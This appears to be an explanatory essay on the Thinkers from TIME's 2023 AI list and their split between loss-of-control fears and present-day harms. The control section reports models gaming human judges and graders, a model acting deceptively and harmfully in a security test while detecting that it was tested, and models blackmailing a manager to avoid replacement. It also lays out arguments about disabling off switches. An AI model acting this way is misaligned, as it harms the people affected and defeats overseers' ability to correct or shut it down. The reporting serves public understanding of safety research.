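# The Thinkers on TIME's 2023 AI list and their disagreement about AI risk

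## How TIME made the list and who its Thinkers were

On 7 September 2023 the American news magazine TIME published its first list of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence (AI). The editors divided the list into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. Most of the Leaders are company heads. The Innovators include writers, musicians and founders of start-ups, and the Shapers are mostly officials, campaigners and policy specialists. Nearly all the Thinkers are researchers. Their section has 24 entries but 25 people, because the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share an entry.

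Many of these 25 disagree about what to fear from AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies current systems, warn of a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender focus on harms that AI systems and their makers already cause, such as discrimination, exploited labour and surveillance, and object that talk of runaway machines draws attention away from these. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the warnings about control are mistaken. Some of the honorees don't belong to any camp.

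TIME listed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds the bleakest view of anyone on the list, under Shapers rather than Thinkers. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI and began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His section is given in a reprint of the full list in the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper; TIME's own profile of him, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), does not name one. The reprint's only omission is Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who appears among the Leaders in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023). With Huang added, the reprint has 97 entries covering 100 people, and TIME's own page also has 97 entries. Two organisations with people on the list also agree with the reprint. CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), a notice from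 the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, places its founder Stuart Russell under Thinkers, and the Heising-Simons Foundation, which funds Gebru's work, places her there too.

The two sections do not correspond to the sides of the dispute about AI risk. The Shapers include Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the best-known warning of extinction, but also Joy Buolamwini, who became known for exposing errors in facial recognition.

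### How the editors chose

TIME's editor in chief described the selection process in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, published the same day as the list (Jacobs, 2023). Editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, which included industry leaders, according to the press release (TIME, 2023). The staff cut hundreds of nominations down to 100 people, and reporters then interviewed nearly all of them. The selection was an editorial judgement that nobody outside the magazine could repeat, since neither account gives a scoring rule, a definition of influence or the names of the people consulted.

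The editors also deliberately chose a range of people, including critics of the industry. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, told readers that the team wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who wrestle with the ethics of AI, and innovators who apply it to social problems. The share of Thinkers who fear extinction therefore can't be used to estimate the share of AI researchers who do, because the editors chose people to show the range of the field and did not draw a sample from it.

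TIME had financial and business ties to the AI industry. Jacobs disclosed that the magazine's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, and that Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs, had also invested in AI companies. The magazine promised to mention these holdings where they were relevant. One of the Leaders, Clara Shih, was chief executive of Salesforce AI. Meta and Intel, which each had an employee on the list, partnered with TIME on events in the following months. These ties are a reason to read the list as the view of a publisher with interests in the industry, though they are not evidence that any company obtained a place for anyone.

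Jacobs called the 100 people "a map of the relationships and power centers driving the development of AI". The method is reasonable for that purpose, because people who work in a field know whom they listen to and whom they have to answer. A place on the list is decent evidence that in mid-2023 journalists and well-connected insiders thought a person's views mattered.

A commentary on TIME's latest list, by The State of AI (2026), points out a weakness in the selection process. Because TIME starts by asking established people for names, the list partly reflects whom the field would like to see recognised. Visibility also comes well after the work that earned it. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) complained that the editors left out the heads of Nvidia and AMD, whose processors run much of the world's AI, but included Paris Hilton and Ben Affleck.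 Huang, who heads Nvidia, had been on the list a year earlier. The editors probably left him out for the sake of variety, not because his influence on AI had collapsed in twelve months.

Hinton and LeCun are both on the list, and they contradict each other on whether advanced AI could escape human control. At least one of these two equally eminent honorees is badly wrong. The list is therefore no evidence of who is right about the dangers, and the arguments have to be judged one by one.

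### The events and terms behind the profiles

The profiles that TIME ran with the list leave much recent history unexplained. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Few products had ever gained users so quickly. By February 2023 generative AI, which produces text, images or video, was on TIME's cover, and in March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

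Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published the pause letter. It asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, according to an excerpt from TIME's profile of Russell that CHAI reprinted. Russell, Bengio and Tegmark were among them, but Hinton, who still worked at Google, was not. Russell told TIME that the letter and similar expressions of concern had made governments more receptive to the case for safety.

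Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. TIME published his reply on 29 March, some months before its AI list, and its page of his articles, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, gives the title as *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*. He called for a total halt to the development of powerful AI, under international agreements that governments would enforce, if necessary, by bombing data centres that broke them. The essay came up at a White House press briefing.

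Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of the technology. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence extinction statement, whose signatories asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among the Thinkers, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and Yi Zeng signed it, while LeCun signed neither document.

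The pause letter asked particular companies to stop work above a stated threshold for a stated period. The extinction statement named a priority but did not specify a remedy. That helps to explain how Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, could sign the statement while his company went on training models, and how Legg and Sutskever, senior scientists at the laboratories that the letter had asked to stop, could sign it too. A signature on the statement shows that someone took the danger seriously in May 2023, but not how likely they thought it was or what they would have given up to reduce it.

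Extinction is the extreme case of what philosophers call existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its prospects. Other terms from the debate appear in the job titles TIME printed. Legg was "Chief AGI Scientist" at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all of those tasks. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Jan Leike was "Superalignment Co-Lead" at OpenAI, and superalignment is the same problem for systems smarter than their supervisors.

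Researchers who study present harms use the term "audit" for a systematic test of a dataset or deployed system for errors or harms, often done by outsiders. Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Rumman Chowdhury all became known partly through such tests. An audit needs an existing system to examine, whereas much of the alignment debate concerns systems that did not yet exist in 2023. This difference in what the two groups accept as evidence is part of the reason they are impatient with each other.

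### The 25 Thinkers

The table gives the posts as TIME printed them in September 2023, arranged by kind of employer.

| Honoree | Post in September 2023 | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | Company |
| Pushmeet Kohli | Vice president of research, Google DeepMind | Company |
| Shakir Mohamed | Research director, Google DeepMind; founder, Deep Learning Indaba | Company |
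| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | Company |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment co-lead, OpenAI | Company |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Company |
| Margaret Mitchell | Chief AI ethics scientist, Hugging Face | Company |
| Kalika Bali | Principal researcher, Microsoft Research India | Company |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | University or academy |
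| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director, Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | University or academy |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | University or academy |
| Fei-Fei Li | Professor, Stanford University | University or academy |
| Yi Zeng | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | University or academy |
| Kate Crawford | Professor, USC Annenberg; founder, Knowing Machines | University or academy |
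| Yejin Choi | Professor, University of Washington | University or academy |
| Emily M. Bender | Professor, University of Washington | University or academy |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Professor and doctoral candidate, Princeton University | University or academy |
| Timnit Gebru | Founder and executive director, Distributed AI Research Institute | Non-profit |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Chief executive and co-founder, Humane Intelligence | Non-profit |
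| Inioluwa Deborah Raji | Fellow, Mozilla Foundation | Non-profit |
| Max Tegmark | Co-founder and president, Future of Life Institute | Non-profit |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Non-profit |
| Paul Scharre | Executive vice president, Center for a New American Security | Non-profit |
| Abeba Birhane | Cognitive scientist | None given |

Eight of the 25 Thinkers worked for companies, ten for universities or academies and six for non-profits. The count is approximate, since Bengio's institute is a research centre with close university ties and Hinton had worked for Google until a few months before. Five of the eight company researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, both of which were trying to build AGI.

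The Thinkers' views on AI risk do not divide neatly by type of employer, though money and position may well shape what they say. Those at companies include LeCun, who dismissed the alarm, Sutskever and Leike, who were leading OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, and Mitchell, whose field is the ethics of existing systems. Russell and Bender both hold university chairs and are on opposite sides. Among the non-profits, Tegmark's and Christiano's were set up to address catastrophic dangers, while Gebru's and Chowdhury's were set up to address the effects of AI on people now.

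Some of the Thinkers have since changed jobs. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and, according to the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superhuman AI safely. OpenAI broke up the superalignment team that year. Leike went to its rival Anthropic, where he was co-leading alignment science when TIME drew up its 2024 list, according to unclemartian's personal index of that list, *TIME100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2025). Li founded World Labs in 2024 to build AI that understands three-dimensional space. LeCun has left Meta and, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2026), is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company he co-founded. Yudkowsky remains at MIRI.

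At least three of these movers are also on the list TIME published in August 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026), names Li, Sutskever and LeCun, and reports that Li is on the cover. All three now run or help to run young companies with their own idea of how to build advanced AI. In 2023, Li was known as a professor, and Sutskever and LeCun as chief scientists. None of the 25 Thinkers from 2023 is among the 26 Leaders or 25 Innovators on the new list (TIME, 2026).

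The sceptics on TIME's list have changed more since 2023 than the builders have. The State of AI observes that the sceptics in 2023 were researchers who worried in public about their own field. The commentary's examples from 2026 are Bernie Sanders, a United States senator; Liz Shuler, the president of the country's largest union federation; and A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, whose company is suing OpenAI. Sanders told TIME that "we have to stop the development of superintelligence". In 2023, the person on the list best known for demanding a halt was Yudkowsky.

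## How AI could escape human control

Yudkowsky wanted a halt because he expects powerful AI to kill everyone. Most of the Thinkers who fear a loss of control are less certain, but they accept some version of the same argument. In that argument, AI systems come to outperform people at nearly everything, and their goals differ from the ones their developers intended. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it, so by the time people notice that the goals are wrong, they can no longer correct them.

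The argument depends on all four steps, but not on machines becoming conscious or coming to hate anyone. The honorees disagree about which steps people could still prevent.

### The four steps

Hinton is the best-known advocate of the claim that machines will outperform people. In February 2023, he had a "slow eureka moment" (TIME, 2023). He had spent his career trying to make machines more like the brain because he assumed the brain was better. Now he thought that digital intelligence might already be better and was only smaller. According to TIME's profile, models were growing at a rate that could give them 100 trillion connections in less than five years, about as many as a human brain has between its neurons.

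In interviews that spring, Hinton said one reason he had changed his mind was that identical copies of a neural network can run on thousands of computers, learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by combining their connection strengths. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. This is a better argument than one based on the number of connections, because equal totals would not show equal ability. A connection in an artificial network is a single number, while a synapse is a living structure with its own chemistry.

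Hinton told TIME that AI would get smarter than people and take over, "and if you want to know what that feels like, ask a chicken". *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023), an Associated Press report, quotes him asking how people would survive that. The chicken remark conveys the stakes but leaves out motive. People keep chickens to eat them, and a machine could be far smarter than people without having any goal that harms them.

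Russell argues that an AI system's goals might be harmful because a machine that pursues a stated objective will sacrifice whatever the statement left out. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compared AI developers to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Large language models add a further difficulty because their developers do not write the goals down. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and more than one goal can produce the same good scores. Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two ways this could end badly. Systems might become very good at improving whatever people can measure, at the expense of what people care about. Or training might favour systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is a good way to score well.

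Russell also gave the standard example of a machine that resists control, a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. Money, computing power and freedom from interference also help with most other goals, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. The reason may be weak, though. A system that does a small task in a few minutes has little to gain from seizing a data centre, so this step in the argument is most convincing for systems that plan over long periods.

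Yudkowsky strongly emphasises his claim that people could not correct a failure to control AI. Engineers usually learn from failures, but in his March 2023 essay for TIME, he argued that nobody would survive this one, so people would have to succeed "on the first really critical try". He added that the AI field would not meet even the standards of rigour that apply to an ordinary road bridge.

The honorees' estimates of the danger differ widely. In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity", and in 2023 he told TIME that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was 99%. By September 2025, he was telling a New York Times reporter that it was 99.5%, according to a reprint in DT Next, *DoomsdAI*. Christiano, in *My Views on "Doom"* (2023), put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. At the end of 2024, Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction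 within 30 years.

People who accept the same argument can still assign very different probabilities to its conclusion. If each of the four steps has a 60% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 13%. For that chance to reach 99%, each step would need a probability of about 99.7%. Yudkowsky objects that people who split a prediction into stages give each stage too low a probability and forget other routes to the same result. This is a fair warning about the method, but it doesn't by itself justify near-certainty.

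### What the profiles recorded in 2023

Bengio came to much the same view as Hinton without discussing it with him. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared himself to someone who believes he has acted well all his life and then learns that he has been building a bomb. He thought the nearest danger was election interference, perhaps as early as the next American election. He doubted that anyone could eliminate the risks, but he wanted to help if researchers could make disaster ten times less likely. That aim makes sense under most estimates of the danger, since it would cut a 20% risk to 2%, for example.

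Both men estimated that AI that outperforms humans at all tasks would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043. They had long thought such dates absurd, but Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had first given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He used to bring up AGI and its risks in job interviews at DeepMind to see how applicants reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said that conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

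Legg also gave a 70% chance that he and others would solve alignment by 2028. If that were independent of his 50% chance of human-level AI by then, the chance of having human-level AI by 2028 without a solution would be half of 30%, or 15%.

Russell's hopes rested on governments, and he felt more optimistic than he had a decade before, according to his profile, which CHAI quoted. In written evidence to the US Senate in July 2023, he defined the problem as how to keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than people (CHAI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). In London, a few days after the list came out, he said that officials were "running around like headless chickens" (Fortune, 2023). He compared them to people who get emails from aliens announcing an invasion and send back an out-of-office reply.

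### Russell's off switch

Russell proposes keeping AI under human control by changing machines' objective. His machines would try to do what people want while remaining uncertain what that is, and would learn about it from people's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out one consequence of this design in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

Suppose a machine is considering an action but does not know how much a person would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or ask by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or use the off switch. The action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which value is correct.

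| Machine's choice | Result if the action is good (0.6) | Result if the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A well-informed person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so asking first yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the average loss the person prevents. A machine whose only goal is to do what the person wants therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working.

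This reason depends on the machine's uncertainty. If the machine is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and asking both yield +10, so even a small drawback to asking, such as a delay, makes it better to act at once.

The value of asking also depends on the person's judgement. Suppose the person judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. Asking then yields 0.6 × 10*q* − 0.4 × 10(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4. That is 5 if the person is right nine times in ten, 2 (the same as acting at once) if they are right six times in ten, and 1 if they toss a coin. In this example, a machine that expects the action to be good gains by asking only if the person is right more often than the machine would be by going ahead.

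That is a problem for a method of controlling superintelligence, which by definition judges most things better than people do. Yudkowsky has made the related objection that once a machine has learned all it can from people's reactions, it has no reason to defer to them, and that if it started with the wrong idea of what to learn, it will keep its mistake. The game gives a machine a good reason to accept correction while it is learning, but doesn't guarantee that it always will. It also describes an idealised machine, and nobody has shown how to give a large language model this kind of uncertainty about its goals.

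### Feedback, automated research and a halt

In his best-known work, Christiano tried to bring a system's goals closer to what people intend. He led the research for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, and Leike and Legg were among his co-authors. People watched pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour and picked the better one. The researchers trained a second network to predict these choices, then trained the machine to score well with that network. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT.

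The same line of experiments showed that human judges can reward a system for merely appearing to do its task. A robot hand trained to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the judges as if it were grasping. A more capable system has more ways to appear successful without doing the task.

Christiano's other line of defence is evaluations, which test whether a system could do serious damage. They do not align the system, but they can reveal the danger while its developers can still hold it back. His Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could gather resources and copy itself, and found that it could not. The testing group became METR, an independent organisation. Christiano then became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he designed and ran tests of leading models for capabilities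 that matter to national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and advises the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MATS's *Paul Christiano*.

Sutskever and Leike wanted AI to do most of the alignment research. In July 2023, OpenAI gave their superalignment team until mid-2027 to solve the alignment problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, as Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike admitted to another host, Rob Wiblin, that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but he thought aligning the next generation of models was much easier. The plan was for people to align a model about as good at research as they are, then use it to help align its successor, and so on. A flawed model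 could pass its flaws on to the next.

The team had some early success. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues, including both leaders, trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model on many language tasks instead of just copying its mistakes. In these experiments, however, the weaker model's errors were not deliberate, and GPT-4 had no incentive to deceive it.

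Sutskever told TIME that parents look after babies despite being far more capable, and that he wanted to imprint the same feeling towards people on AI. Hinton took up a similar idea in 2025, when he said that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. Parents show that such care is possible, but it evolved over millions of years, and no one knows how to train it into a machine. Legg's approach relies more on reasoning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he proposed systems that understand the world and human ethics well and weigh their options against those ethics before acting.

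Tegmark and Yudkowsky would rather not build machines that outperform people until someone knows how to control them. Tegmark argues for a pause because he sees companies as caught in "a race to the bottom", in which none can stop alone. No pause followed his letter, and Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, observed that companies had instead sped up. Tegmark still counted the letter as a success because it had made worry about AI respectable, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite shutdown because he does not expect researchers to solve alignment during any plausible pause.

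### The steps tested in 2025 and 2026

The claim that machines will outperform people has gained the most support. AI systems already beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, though not at every task. On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported that month in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, which is well short of superintelligence. His forecast deserves some weight because he has hardly changed his date in more than twenty years, while the rest of the field has moved towards it. Sutskever gave a longer timeline in November 2025, telling the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20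 years away.

There is also better evidence now that training can produce goals nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader would score one behaviour highly while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behaviour it chose. Later versions were more likely to choose the behaviour the grader would score highly. This resembles what Christiano feared in 2019, although the run included no safety training and the finding concerns one family of models.

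Another case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reported that an Anthropic model had taken harmful and deceptive action against a real software project during a cybersecurity test. No harm resulted, and the testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was real and unconnected with the test. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is a problem for Legg's hope, because the model could evidently recognise the right answer and still not act on it. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

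Neither study shows a system trying to gain power for itself. The closest evidence of that comes from staged experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into simulated offices. Some models that discovered a plan to replace them blackmailed the manager responsible. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, so the result shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

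Bengio's later research addresses this same step. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a system with two parts. One proposes theories that explain the data, the other answers questions by weighing those theories, and neither has goals to pursue in the world. A system without such goals has no reason to gather resources or resist its operators. It could also check the actions other AI systems propose, estimating the chance of harm and blocking an action if that chance is too high. The plan has a commercial weakness, since customers pay for systems that act. Bengio had said in an interview for *Yoshua Bengio* (Pillay, 2024) that making AI more capable was acceptable if work on safety kept pace, but that at the leading companies it did not.

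In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that people would get only one try. They point out that evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Similarly, they expect training to produce systems with strange preferences that appear only once the systems have new options. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of the book, Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, objects that the single-try claim depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, for which the book offers little argument. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from systems too weak to take over may not apply to one that can. So far the record favours Collier, because researchers have caught and studied several failures without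 a catastrophe, but it can't settle the matter, since none of those systems could have taken over.

The ability to correct mistakes also doesn't help if companies won't spend the money or time to do it. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Leike resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, and his team had struggled to get computing power, according to TIME's *Jan Leike*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later promised at least 20% of computing power for safety work across the whole company, a much broader category than superalignment. These events support Tegmark's point about competition, but they don't refute the idea of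 using AI to align AI. Leike pursues that idea at Anthropic and was still optimistic in September 2024.

Sutskever was gentler when he left OpenAI, saying he believed it would build AGI safely, according to TIME's *Ilya Sutskever* (2024). But his new company, Safe Superintelligence, promised to stay out of a "competitive rat race". Kalvapalle (2025) quotes a statement in which its founders also plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It is hard to see how a company could do both for long if the two conflicted.

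Russell told the Swiss public broadcaster that governments had woken up to AI in 2023 (Swissinfo, *In 2023 governments woke up to the realities of AI*), but they have been less steady than he had hoped. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and removed "safety" from the name of the institute where Christiano had worked. That October, Tegmark's organisation called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Bengio and Russell signed the call, as did Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter. By August 2026, Tegmark had told TIME for *Max Tegmark* (2026) that he had seen more movement in American policy in three months than in the previous decade. The highest safety grade his organisation gave any of the big AI companies that summer was a C+.

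## How AI systems and their makers harm people now

Nine of the Thinkers study AI systems that people already use, while the argument about loss of control mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet. These nine find harm at every stage, from gathering the data to selling the finished product, and they hold the companies responsible for it.

### Data, labour and energy

Abeba Birhane examined the text and images that developers scrape, or copy in bulk, from the internet to train models. These collections were growing from millions of items to billions, but few people checked them for harmful material, according to Fana's *Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane among the TIME100 Most Influential People* (2023), which closely follows TIME's profile. Birhane became known in 2020 for helping to find racist and misogynistic terms in an MIT image library, according to Silicon Republic's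 *Trinity professor Abeba Birhane named in Time 100 AI list* (2023), and MIT withdrew the library.

Birhane said in an interview for ABC News' *AI industry is influencing the world* that many researchers at large companies assumed abuse and errors would average out in a big enough dataset. She and her colleagues tested this in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023). They used a program to detect hateful captions in two public datasets of captioned images, one with about 400 million items and the other with about 2 billion. The rate was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. Since that dataset is five times the size, it would contain about 5.6 times as many hateful captions.

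Larger datasets don't always make the models trained on them more biased. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane and colleagues showed photographs of faces to 14 models trained on these datasets. Among the larger models, those trained on more data were 65% more likely to label a Black man a criminal, but among the smaller models they were 20% less likely to do so. There is stronger evidence for her complaint that nobody was checking the datasets. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in the collection that includes the larger dataset, and the publisher withdrew the collection for cleaning.

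Rumman Chowdhury objects to scraping even when the material is harmless. She told TIME that companies took what people had freely posted and now charge them for the output while destroying some of their livelihoods. Birhane hoped that lawsuits would make companies more careful. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

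Timnit Gebru is mainly concerned about the people who prepare the data for AI systems and clean up the results. These workers label examples, rate answers and read violent material so that a filter can learn to block it. Some earn as little as $1.32 an hour, according to Rolling Stone India. TIME reported in January 2023 that a contractor in Kenya paid such wages for work on OpenAI's filter. Gebru told TIME that portraying machines as sentient was part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on" (*Timnit Gebru*, 2023).

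Research into this labour is one of two tracks at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded in 2021. DAIR helped to fund a project in which data workers investigate their own industry. For one of its reports, Data Workers' Inquiry (2024), a former content moderator drew on her own experience and on interviews and questionnaires with more than 15 people. A sample like that can show how the work affects some people, but not how common the harm is. Medical reports filed in a Kenyan court in December 2024 were more systematic. They recorded diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, although these people had mostly been moderating a social network, not training a language model.

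Kate Crawford traces AI's supply chain in *Atlas of AI* (2021), starting at a lithium mine in Nevada because AI depends on minerals as well as code. She told Renewable Matter that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, and said in Green European Journal that generative AI needs more data, more hidden workers and more energy than earlier kinds. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that. Google estimated that the median text request to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours, a trivial amount, so the environmental case rests on the industry's total growth and where it builds rather than on any one person's use.

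### Fluent text and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Emily Bender thinks people are too ready to believe that a system that writes well understands what it writes. She told TIME there is "danger inherent in people thinking it understands". She and Alexander Koller illustrated the mistake in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that listens in on a cable between two islands. It learns to predict the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never seen an island and can't help when the other asks how to fend off a bear. Margaret Mitchell similarly told TIME that people misuse the word "learn" to pretend that machines learn as humans do.

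In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell (under a pseudonym) described a language model as a system that stitches words together according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. They drew on existing research rather than new experiments to question whether models should keep growing. They argued that a large set of training data isn't necessarily diverse, a point Gebru later summarized for The Markup. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.

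She also recalled the paper's example of a Palestinian man who was arrested after he posted "good morning" on Facebook and the site's software translated it as "attack them". The translation was so fluent that it showed no sign of a mistake. This danger could persist as models improve, because people who see fewer errors may stop looking for them.

Gebru lost her job at Google, where she and Mitchell led the ethical AI team, over the paper. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw it or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for doing so and offered to agree on a leaving date if the company refused them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a petition supporting her, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google fired Mitchell the following February, saying she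 had broken its code of conduct. Either way, managers tried to keep the company's name off research that criticised its products, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's own ethics team.

Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, said the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. He was partly right about energy. The paper repeated an estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Patterson, Dean and others calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the estimate was 88 times too high. The paper's main practical advice, that developers should not collect more data than they can document, does not depend on that estimate.

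Bender's view of what models can do has fared worse. She and Koller asked GPT-2 about the bear and got useless advice, whereas current models answer such questions easily. She also told TIME that a system would need magic to learn anything absent from its training data, but models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Bender can still say that this is not understanding, since she ties meaning to what speakers intend to communicate. But if no performance could count against her claim, it can't be used to predict what these systems will be able to do.

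### Products that do not work as sold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine which kinds of AI live up to their makers' claims, and they correct exaggerations on both sides. When a study seemed to show in July 2023 that ChatGPT was getting "dumber", they explained that people had grossly oversimplified the findings, Semafor reported. They are most critical of predictive AI, which scores people on what they will do or what will happen to them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* that it will probably never work, because human behaviour is inherently hard to predict. Even a better algorithm can't recover facts that nobody recorded or foresee accidents.

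One of their examples is software that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers tested it independently in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

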